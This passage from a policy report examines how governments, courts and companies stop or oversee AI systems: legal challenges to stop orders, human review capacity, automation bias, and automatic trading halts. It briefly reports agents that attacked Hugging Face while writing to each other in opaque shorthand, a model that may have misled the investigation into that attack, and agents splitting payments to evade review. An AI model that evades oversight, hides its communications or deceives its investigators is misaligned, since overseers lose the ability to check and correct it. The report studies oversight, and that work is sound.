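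The Fifth Circuit (2013), the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the contempt finding by two votes to one. It agreed that the department had immediately tried to avoid the effect of the injunction. But Feldman's order only forbade the department to enforce the first ban and did not prohibit a second. Elrod (2012), dissenting from an earlier version of the ruling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, thought the majority should have judged the department's conduct as a whole instead of act by act.

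Feldman cancelled the ban because he found fault with the department's reasons, which left the department free to impose another ban with better ones. In one sense this is how judicial review should work, since the department had to explain itself better. But the department lifted the second ban in October 2010, so Hornbeck's victory suspended the prohibition for 20 days out of about four and a half months.

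A judge can prevent this by also forbidding any new order that is substantially the same. Such a ban could be dangerous with AI if investigators found better evidence a week later. The judge could instead let officials issue a new order only after showing the court what had changed.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic challenged its exclusion from military work. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had excluded the company as a "supply-chain risk", a supplier whose products might endanger national security. The department did not try to switch off Anthropic's Claude models for ordinary customers, but the case is still the best available test of how courts respond when the government uses security powers against an AI company.

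- **24 February:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
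- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two separate statutes.
- **9 March:** Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.
- **26 March:** Judge Lin, in California, granted a preliminary injunction against the measures in her case.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation.
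- **27 August:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one.

Lin found several faults with the designation. The statute in her case covers sabotage by "an adversary", whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The statute also gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. He had to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but his file included this finding with no discussion of milder measures. The department's rules required an intelligence official to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, assessed it instead.

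Michael's four-page memo, written after the public announcement, was the government's only justification. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. He repeated the warning to the court on 17 March and dropped it a week later.

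Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that it had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, without showing any urgency that would excuse this. She cancelled the designation. By contrast, when the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors in the listing of Hesai as a Chinese military company, it left the listing in place while officials corrected them. Lin's ruling does not oblige the department to buy Claude.

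The D.C. Circuit weighed the harms differently in its *Order* (2026) of 8 April. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable losses, because the company could not recover the money if it won. But they gave more weight to the military's need to choose its own AI suppliers during a war. They left the designation in force without deciding who was likely to win, and promised a fast hearing.

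The refusal came 28 days after Anthropic's emergency request. The June order against the Fable and Mythos models lasted 19 days, so a request handled at that speed would have been decided after the order ended. The department's 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products from its systems passed on 1 September, more than three weeks before the final ruling.

### Why the second court disagreed

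The statute before the D.C. Circuit was broader. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable and read ambiguous wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

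The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

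The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the department had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

As a result, Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation while the other remains in force. The government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the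 court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Does the case confirm the fear of misuse?

Thierer's worry that officials could misuse a kill switch to punish a company looks realistic after the Anthropic case. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened either to designate the company a security risk or to compel its services under a law for suppliers essential to national security. It is hard to see how the company could have been both a security risk and essential to national security.

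Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin underrated the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. The military has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order, but it could have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make that easier. Thayer's argument also does not justify making contractors stop using Claude for non-military work, and neither court upheld that part of the ban.

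The two rulings suggest that courts can restrain misuse, but that much depends on a statute's wording. A judge could test whether Anthropic was "an adversary", but "any person" who might "manipulate" a product could describe almost any software supplier. A stop law for AI therefore needs narrow triggers, and the official who assesses the danger should not be negotiating with the company about something else. The law should also specify whether officials may use older powers after losing in court, because a company may otherwise have to win several lawsuits to lift one restriction.

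### The nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is a private company, but English courts can review its decisions because it has regulatory functions under an Act of Parliament. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel doubled to more than $100,000 a tonne within hours. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 am and later that day cancelled all the morning's trades, worth about $12 billion, according to Stephenson Harwood's *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*. The exchange feared that the price would cause some members to default and spread losses through the market.

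Suspending trading stopped further harm, and cancelling the trades undid some of the harm already done, which few stop orders can do. But cancellation moved the losses to other traders. The hedge fund Elliott, which had sold nickel at the high prices, claimed it lost about $456 million in profit. A second trader, Jane Street, put its loss at about $15 million, as The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange* reports. Jane Street argued that people should be able to rely on trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

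The High Court heard the case over three days in June 2023 and ruled for the exchange on 29 November, 631 days after the cancellation. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal on 7 October 2024, 944 days after the cancellation. One of its judges called the price movement "a once in a generation event", according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

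The exchange won largely because its rules already gave it the power to cancel trades. The Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, but they had always been subject to cancellation, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains. A regulator that wants to reverse a runaway AI agent's transactions would be safer with a power that everyone knew about beforehand.

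### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on this data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. On 11 April the authority published a list of changes for OpenAI to make by the end of the month, including clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

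OpenAI got its service back by making changes, without a court ruling on the emergency order. The published conditions probably helped, because OpenAI knew what would satisfy the authority. Anthropic had no list of conditions when the government halted Fable.

In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The dates show how long a company may wait to learn whether a regulator's wider case was sound. The annulment does not show that the emergency order was unlawful, because the fine was a separate decision.

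### How long the courts took

| Restriction | From order to first court decision | From order to latest ruling | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling ban | 25 days | Almost 3 years, on contempt | Blocked, then replaced 20 days later |
| Anthropic, California case | 27 days | 181 days | Blocked, then cancelled |
| Anthropic, Washington case | 36 days | 206 days | In force throughout |
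| Nickel cancellation | 631 days | 944 days | Upheld |
| ChatGPT in Italy | No ruling on the order | No ruling on the order | Lifted after 29 days |

A legislature can shorten these times and decide who bears the cost of a mistake. It has at least five choices to make.

A stop order can be set to expire automatically unless officials justify extending it, so that it cannot stay in force through neglect. But a dangerous system might then restart because investigators were still working or had missed a filing date. Officials could also keep issuing new orders, so the law should require fresh evidence or a judge's consent for each renewal.

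A hearing within days of a stop order can expose a simple mistake. Fifteen days after Anthropic sued, the government dropped its claim that the company could switch off Claude during military operations. A conversation before the designation might have prevented the mistake. But the people who understand an emergency may be too busy containing it to prepare for court. The first hearing could therefore decide only whether there is enough evidence to continue the stop for another week or two, and a fuller hearing could follow.

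**Closed evidence.** Officials may need to hide how they learned of a danger, or a technique that attackers could copy. But a company cannot correct evidence it hasn't seen. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence on a party's behalf, but once the lawyer has seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with the party. For AI, it would often be enough to withhold the evidence from the public but show it to the developer, because the developer already knows more about its model than the government does. Secrecy may also be unnecessary, as when the government filed its entire record against Anthropic on the court's public docket.

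Compensating companies for wrongful stops would be fair and would give officials a reason to be careful. It would also let a judge leave an order in force during a lawsuit with less risk of injustice, because the state would have to repay the company's losses if the order proved wrongful. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's losses as irreparable because the company could not recover them.

It is hard to decide which stops count as wrongful. In the earlier payment-network example, officials should stop an agent once the chance of an attack exceeds 2 per cent. If they stopped 50 agents at that threshold, on average 49 would be harmless. Compensating the owners of those 49 at $100 million each would cost $4.9 billion for every attack prevented, and few agencies would dare to act. It would be better to compensate owners when officials lacked reasonable evidence or broke the law, not whenever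 an agent turned out to be harmless. The LME has even stronger protection, as it is immune from damages claims over its regulatory work, except for human-rights claims, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024).

**Liability for failing to stop.** Officials who can be penalized only for stopping a system have a reason to wait. Perez argues that the law should assign responsibility for stops that fail or come too late as well as for wrongful ones. But if officials had to pay damages for every attack they failed to prevent, they might shut down anything suspicious. American law generally bars damages claims over federal officials' discretionary choices, partly to avoid such pressure.

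A narrower duty could require officials who receive a credible warning to decide within a fixed time and record why they did or did not act. A court could then order them to make an overdue decision without dictating the outcome. Companies could face stricter liability, since they control the systems and can prepare. Britain's financial regulator fined the London Metal Exchange £9.2 million in March 2025 for weak controls during the nickel crisis, even though the exchange had won the court case over its cancellation of trades.

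## Checking machine decisions one by one

If a bank's software wrongly refuses a few loans a day, the bank can have people check the software's decisions instead of shutting it down. The bank needs enough reviewers to keep up with the software, and they need to notice its mistakes.

### How many reviewers it takes

The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is:

> reviewers = decisions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

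Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, each of which makes one consequential decision an hour, such as paying an invoice or deleting a customer's file. If a person needs two minutes to check a decision, the company needs 30,000 × 2 ÷ 60 = 1,000 reviewers working at once. Both rates are assumptions, and the result doesn't allow for breaks or busy periods. If the agents run all 168 hours of the week and each reviewer works 40, the company has to employ 4,200 people.

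Software developers have already run into this problem. Anthropic uses its own models to write most of its code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

Decisions arrive unevenly, so a queue can form even when reviewers have enough time on average. The table assumes that one reviewer handles an average of 30 decisions an hour, that decisions arrive at random, and that review times vary.

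| Decisions arriving per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait | Average delay, including the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Between 24 and 29 decisions an hour, the work rises by about a fifth and the delay becomes six times as long. A reviewer with little spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell before the next one begins. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this kind of work:

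> average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × (1 + variation) ÷ 2 × average review time

Load is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. Variation is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. It is 0 if every review takes the same time, and it is 1 in the table. At 24 decisions an hour, the wait is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 8 minutes.

The wait for a review depends heavily on how much review times vary. If 19 reviews in 20 take one minute and the other takes 21, the average is still two minutes, but the wait at 24 decisions an hour rises from 8 minutes to 23, because other decisions queue behind the long review. AI can create this pattern. People can usually approve its drafts quickly, but an error they miss may later take hours to repair. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that an office can therefore spend less time on the average task while every task waits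 longer, but they did not measure this in a real office.

Decisions wait much less when a large team shares the queue. Ten reviewers who share 290 decisions an hour are each as busy as the single reviewer in the table's 29-an-hour row, but the average wait is about 5 minutes instead of 58, because one of them is nearly always about to become free. So a company with hundreds of reviewers could keep them very busy without long waits, as long as its agents act independently of one another.

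Agents that run on the same model may all submit more decisions at the same time. Suppose the company has 1,250 reviewers, a quarter more than it normally needs, and a shared fault makes all 30,000 agents submit twice as many decisions for one hour. The reviewers would not catch up until four hours after the surge began. The surge might also contain the decisions that most need checking.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long people have to undo the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to do so. If a bank can recall a payment within 30 minutes and a reviewer gets 24 payments an hour, about one review in 20 will finish too late to recall the payment. At 29 payments an hour, most reviews will finish too late.

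The company could hold each payment until someone approves it, which prevents the loss but makes suppliers wait. If the review queue is too slow, *SARC* requires the company to add reviewers, send them fewer cases, ban that type of action or refuse it by default.

### When reviewers hurry

A company can also shorten its queue by shortening the reviews. At 20 seconds each, the 30,000 decisions would need 167 reviewers instead of 1,000. Bartolucci and Vivo found that, because time spent on one case delays all the others, the efficient choice for reviewers as the queue grows is to let more cases through unchecked and check the rest less closely.

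*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed limit on review time, for example 100 hours a week for all examiners together, so that nobody has to rush. This limit lengthens the queue. If 120 hours of work arrived every week, the backlog would grow by 20 hours a week and reach more than ten weeks' work within a year.

People who use AI agents face a small version of this problem when an agent asks permission for each step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched approval off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, so a user might, for example, approve a routine-looking command to run a script without seeing its contents.

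*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic have both told the US government that approval fatigue is a central weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should ask a person only about uncertain or high-impact actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

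The best-known account of very short reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said they mainly checked that the target was male. They also said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

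The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said its systems only help analysts, who must independently examine whether each target is lawful. The testimony is anonymous and the army disputes it, so it cannot establish how long reviews usually took. If the officer's account is accurate, he had enough time to confirm a target's sex but not to examine why the program had chosen that target.

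### Reading the Hugging Face messages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. At an assumed 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them. The agents wrote them in about five days, so five people reading around the clock could barely have kept up.

Thirty seconds is optimistic, though, because the agents wrote in a dense private shorthand. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found individual messages hard to understand without a lot of context. Much of that context was in about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). If each transcript had only a million tokens, a person reading 250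 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacker had submitted malicious code under an innocent-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

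METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The investigators still concluded that they could not have done the work in that time without AI.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. Researchers have measured this automation bias most carefully in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results:

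| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong after a bad suggestion. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and 30 per cent of the later ones were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate from a tool. It is hard to say how this affected the result, since frequent errors might make doctors suspicious and rare ones might catch them off guard.

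A 2023 experiment tested 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. According to Bauer, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. This doesn't show that the clinicians did worse with AI, because they might have made fewer errors overall even if a larger share were copied from the machine.

More recent studies are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw AI advice that they could follow or ignore, and then answered again. The rate of automation bias, defined as changing an answer to match wrong AI advice, was below 10 per cent in both groups. Answering first may have helped, because it gave participants an opinion of their own to defend. The experiment also measured only one kind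 of failure and did not test whether people notice something the machine has missed, which an AI agent's reviewer often has to do.

Motivation seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who can approve a decision with one click but must write a paragraph to object has a similar reason not to object. Employers could easily make approving and objecting take equal effort.

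*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. When experts did something close to their real job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram results suggest that expertise alone is not enough, but a trained reviewer with time and a reason to care will probably do better than most of the experiments suggest.

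Working conditions can undo that advantage. Reviewers who approve correct outputs all day may lose the skill to catch a rare wrong one, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this can go unnoticed until something fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, including doing the same task without AI. It also recommends that people not review outputs they would benefit from approving. For example, a sales manager would not check an agent whose sales increase the manager's bonus.

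### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many laws allow automated decisions only if a person oversees them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require meaningful human involvement.

Green argued that all of the policies depend on people doing something that, according to the research, they do badly. He also thought the policies could themselves cause harm, because a government can defend a faulty program by pointing to the official who approves its results. If the program then does damage, that official may take the blame.

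Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use the algorithm. This sensibly puts the burden on the organisation that chose the system, but the agency would need to repeat the experiment whenever the program or the workload changed.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied to this kind of criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They pointed out that lawmakers involve people in automated decisions for many reasons besides correcting errors. A person can keep a service running when the machine fails, explain a decision, take responsibility for it or deliberately slow it down. Someone losing a benefit may also feel they deserve to be heard by a human, even if the outcome stays the same.

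This is a good reason not to judge every reviewer by how many errors they catch. A conversation with a benefits officer may be worth having even if the officer rarely changes the result. But the same argument can't justify a law that relies on the reviewer for safety. A person who approves an agent's payments in order to prevent fraud has failed if the fraud goes through, however courteous or accountable they are. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to decide which role a reviewer should serve, because a reviewer who must be fast, sympathetic and accurate at once may do none of these well.

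### Penalties as proof of real oversight

A customer can see that a company has appointed a reviewer but not whether that reviewer could still catch an error. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models one solution, in which a company promises to pay a large sum if its human oversight fails. A company whose reviewers are only for show would find that promise too expensive.

The payment has to be larger than the customer's loss because the customer cannot always prove the failure. Suppose customers could normally prove 80 per cent of failures, but the checking software shares a model with the system it checks and so conceals 40 per cent of those. The chance of proof is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent, and the payment must be at least 1 ÷ 0.48, or about 2.1, times the loss.

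English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer makes two main assumptions about how they would treat this one:

- If a court accepts that keeping human oversight working is a legitimate interest, it enforces the whole payment, which in his English example is four times the loss. Otherwise it awards only the loss.
- The court accepts that interest only if the payment businesses expect courts to enforce is high enough to distinguish real oversight from pretence.

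Expectations then become self-fulfilling. If businesses expect courts to enforce more than about 1.8 times the loss, the expected multiple rises to four, but if they expect less, it falls to one. At that level no promise can prove anything, and customers stop paying extra for oversight they cannot verify. A temporary loss of insurance could push a market down to this level, and the return of insurance would not by itself reverse the fall.

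The result depends on the second assumption, and Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports it. A computer has checked part of the proof, but that confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. A judge might recognise the interest because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, whatever the market expects, and the trap would then disappear. Companies might also avoid the problem by writing the payment into the contract as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties does not cover.

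The model concerns trust, not speed, so it cannot show how many decisions a person can check. A regulator could test that more directly by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The result would depend on which errors the regulator chose, and reviewers might be more careful if they knew they were being tested, but the test would not require a court ruling.

### Review bodies that face millions of decisions

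Social media companies make more automated decisions than any panel could check, and two bodies that hear appeals against those decisions have handled the volume differently.

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. It chooses a few appeals, issues binding rulings on whether Meta should have removed a post, and makes recommendations that Meta may reject, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions, or about one for every 100,000 appeals. It has since added faster procedures. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an expedited decision for cases about violence after Venezuela's election.

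Spending ten minutes on each of those 1.3 million appeals would have taken about 217,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people, which Meta could afford. The Board instead examines very few cases in depth and tries to change the rules that apply to the rest. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). A response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta changed its rules, and even a good recommendation comes too late for most people who appealed.

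The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. It had decided more than 1,500 of these and expected to finish the rest within weeks, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Unlike the Board, it tries to decide every eligible case, which it can do because few people use it. However, the monthly number of eligible disputes grew more than sixfold between December 2024 and August 2025.

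Appeals Centre Europe's biggest difficulty has been getting evidence. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, platforms could not or would not provide the content it needed in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. More reviewers would not solve this. An AI company could obstruct a review panel in the same way unless the law required it to hand over the records with each case.

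Reviewing only the decisions that people contest greatly reduces the work. If one person in a hundred objected, the company with 30,000 agents would need 10 reviewers at two minutes per case, or 100 if a fair hearing took 20 minutes. But people can't object if they don't know that a machine has judged them, as with the Dutch fraud program SyRI, or if they never notice that an agent has stolen their data.

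### Sampling, selecting and using AI to help

An organisation that cannot check everything can check a random sample, concentrate on the riskiest decisions, or use AI to speed up the reviewers.

Random sampling is the easiest way to learn how often a system goes wrong. METR took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. This allowed it to estimate that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity, and reading all the messages would have added little to that estimate.

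A sample is much worse at finding rare events. If reviewers find no errors in 100 decisions, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 21,600 errors a day among the 720,000 decisions our company's agents make. A reviewer who checks 1 per cent of decisions has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. If the same fault affected 50 decisions, the reviewer would have about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the fault would have to affect 300 for that chance to reach 95 per cent. A regulator can therefore use sampling to learn that a biased lending program needs to stop, but will probably miss a single ruinous payment.

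**Risk-based selection** sends reviewers the decisions most likely to do harm, such as large payments or permanent deletions. This uses their time better if the risk scores are accurate. But errors in decisions that look routine go unreviewed, and an agent could avoid review by splitting one large payment into several small ones.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, in which states must keep payment errors below a target. The main simulation assumed that AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags, so 64 per cent of detectable errors are corrected. When AI flagged only 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if they reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if they also used ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were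 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped because it could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. The results depend on assumed rates, but they support keeping some reviewers on unflagged cases.

**AI-assisted review** lets people check more decisions in the same time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it on debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the defendant has not responded. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's papers met each legal requirement. When an AI assistant pointed them to the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 per cent, and they took over 25 per cent less time. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about the size of the debt.

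This is encouraging because the assistant made people both faster and more accurate. It probably worked well because reviewers could check whether the cited passage supported the answer. METR's investigators had no such easy check. An assistant may also make the same mistakes as the system under review. Bauer cites a 2025 evaluation of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Using a different company's model reduces this risk but does not remove it.

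For the 30,000 decisions an hour in the example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Reviewers needed at any moment | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,000 | Reviewers tire and approve without looking |
| Random 1 per cent | 10 | Misses almost every individual error |
| Riskiest 5 per cent, two minutes each | 50 | Misses errors that look safe |
| Riskiest 5 per cent, ten minutes each | 250 | Misses errors that look safe |
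| Check everything with AI help, a quarter faster | 750 | Reviewer and assistant miss the same errors |

The last row assumes that the time saved on debt cases would carry over to an agent's decisions, which nobody has shown.

These methods work better together. With 100 reviewers, the company could assign ten to a random 1 per cent of decisions and have the other 90 spend ten minutes on each of the riskiest ones. The random sample would show whether the risk score was missing a common type of error. The 90 could examine 540 decisions an hour, just under 2 per cent of the total. About 97 per cent of decisions would still take effect without human review, so the company should let its agents act alone only where it can reverse or tolerate their errors.

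## Limits that stop a system before a person decides

People can't check most of what a fast system does, but they can set limits for it in advance. In a pre-authorised stop, a machine halts the system when the system crosses a limit, and people review the halt afterwards. Nobody has to name a culprit, notify an authority, prove a case or wait for a ruling during the emergency. Only detection and shutdown still take time, and a machine can do both in a fraction of a second.

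A fixed limit also helps when people have time to act but hesitate. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches, according to research that Perez cites.

American stock exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988, so financial markets offer the most evidence on how well such limits work.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

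On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program started at 2:32 pm and had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion, by 2:45.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to prevent avalanches of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level and so push it down further. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, buying interest had grown and prices stabilised, according to the CFTC and SEC's joint report, *Findings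 Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

We can't tell from one recovery whether the pause caused it, but no judge or regulator could have intervened so quickly. The pause gave other traders a moment to respond, but it didn't stop the selling program. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept running in a rising market until 2:51.

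The pause covered only one contract, and at about the same time buyers were withdrawing from many individual shares, some of which traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 pm. The market-wide halt did not take effect because it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 per cent. After 2:30 pm, even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered it.

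### Market halts and trading kill switches

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule halting trading for five minutes in any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The first halt, in Washington Post shares, followed mistaken trades. The system that replaced this rule blocks trades outside a price band, and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

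| Limit | What sets it off | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| American market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close | All share trading, for 15 minutes at the first two levels and for the rest of the day at the third |
| American single-share pause | The price is stuck at the edge of its band, usually 5 per cent from its recent average for large companies and 10 per cent for most others | Trading in that share, for five minutes |
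| Brokers' controls under US Rule 15c3-5 | An order exceeds the broker's limits on credit, price or size, or looks like a duplicate | That order, before it reaches an exchange |
| EU "kill functionality" | The trading firm decides there is an emergency | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders |

MIT Sloan gives the market-wide thresholds.

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, lets each broker set its own limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the controls that apply them, so it can't simply leave them to a customer. It must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

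A 2017 EU regulation on algorithmic trading requires a firm to have "kill functionality", which means it can cancel its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A person may still have to decide to use the kill functionality, so it is a pre-authorised stop only if the firm connects it to an automatic limit. It can't reverse completed trades.

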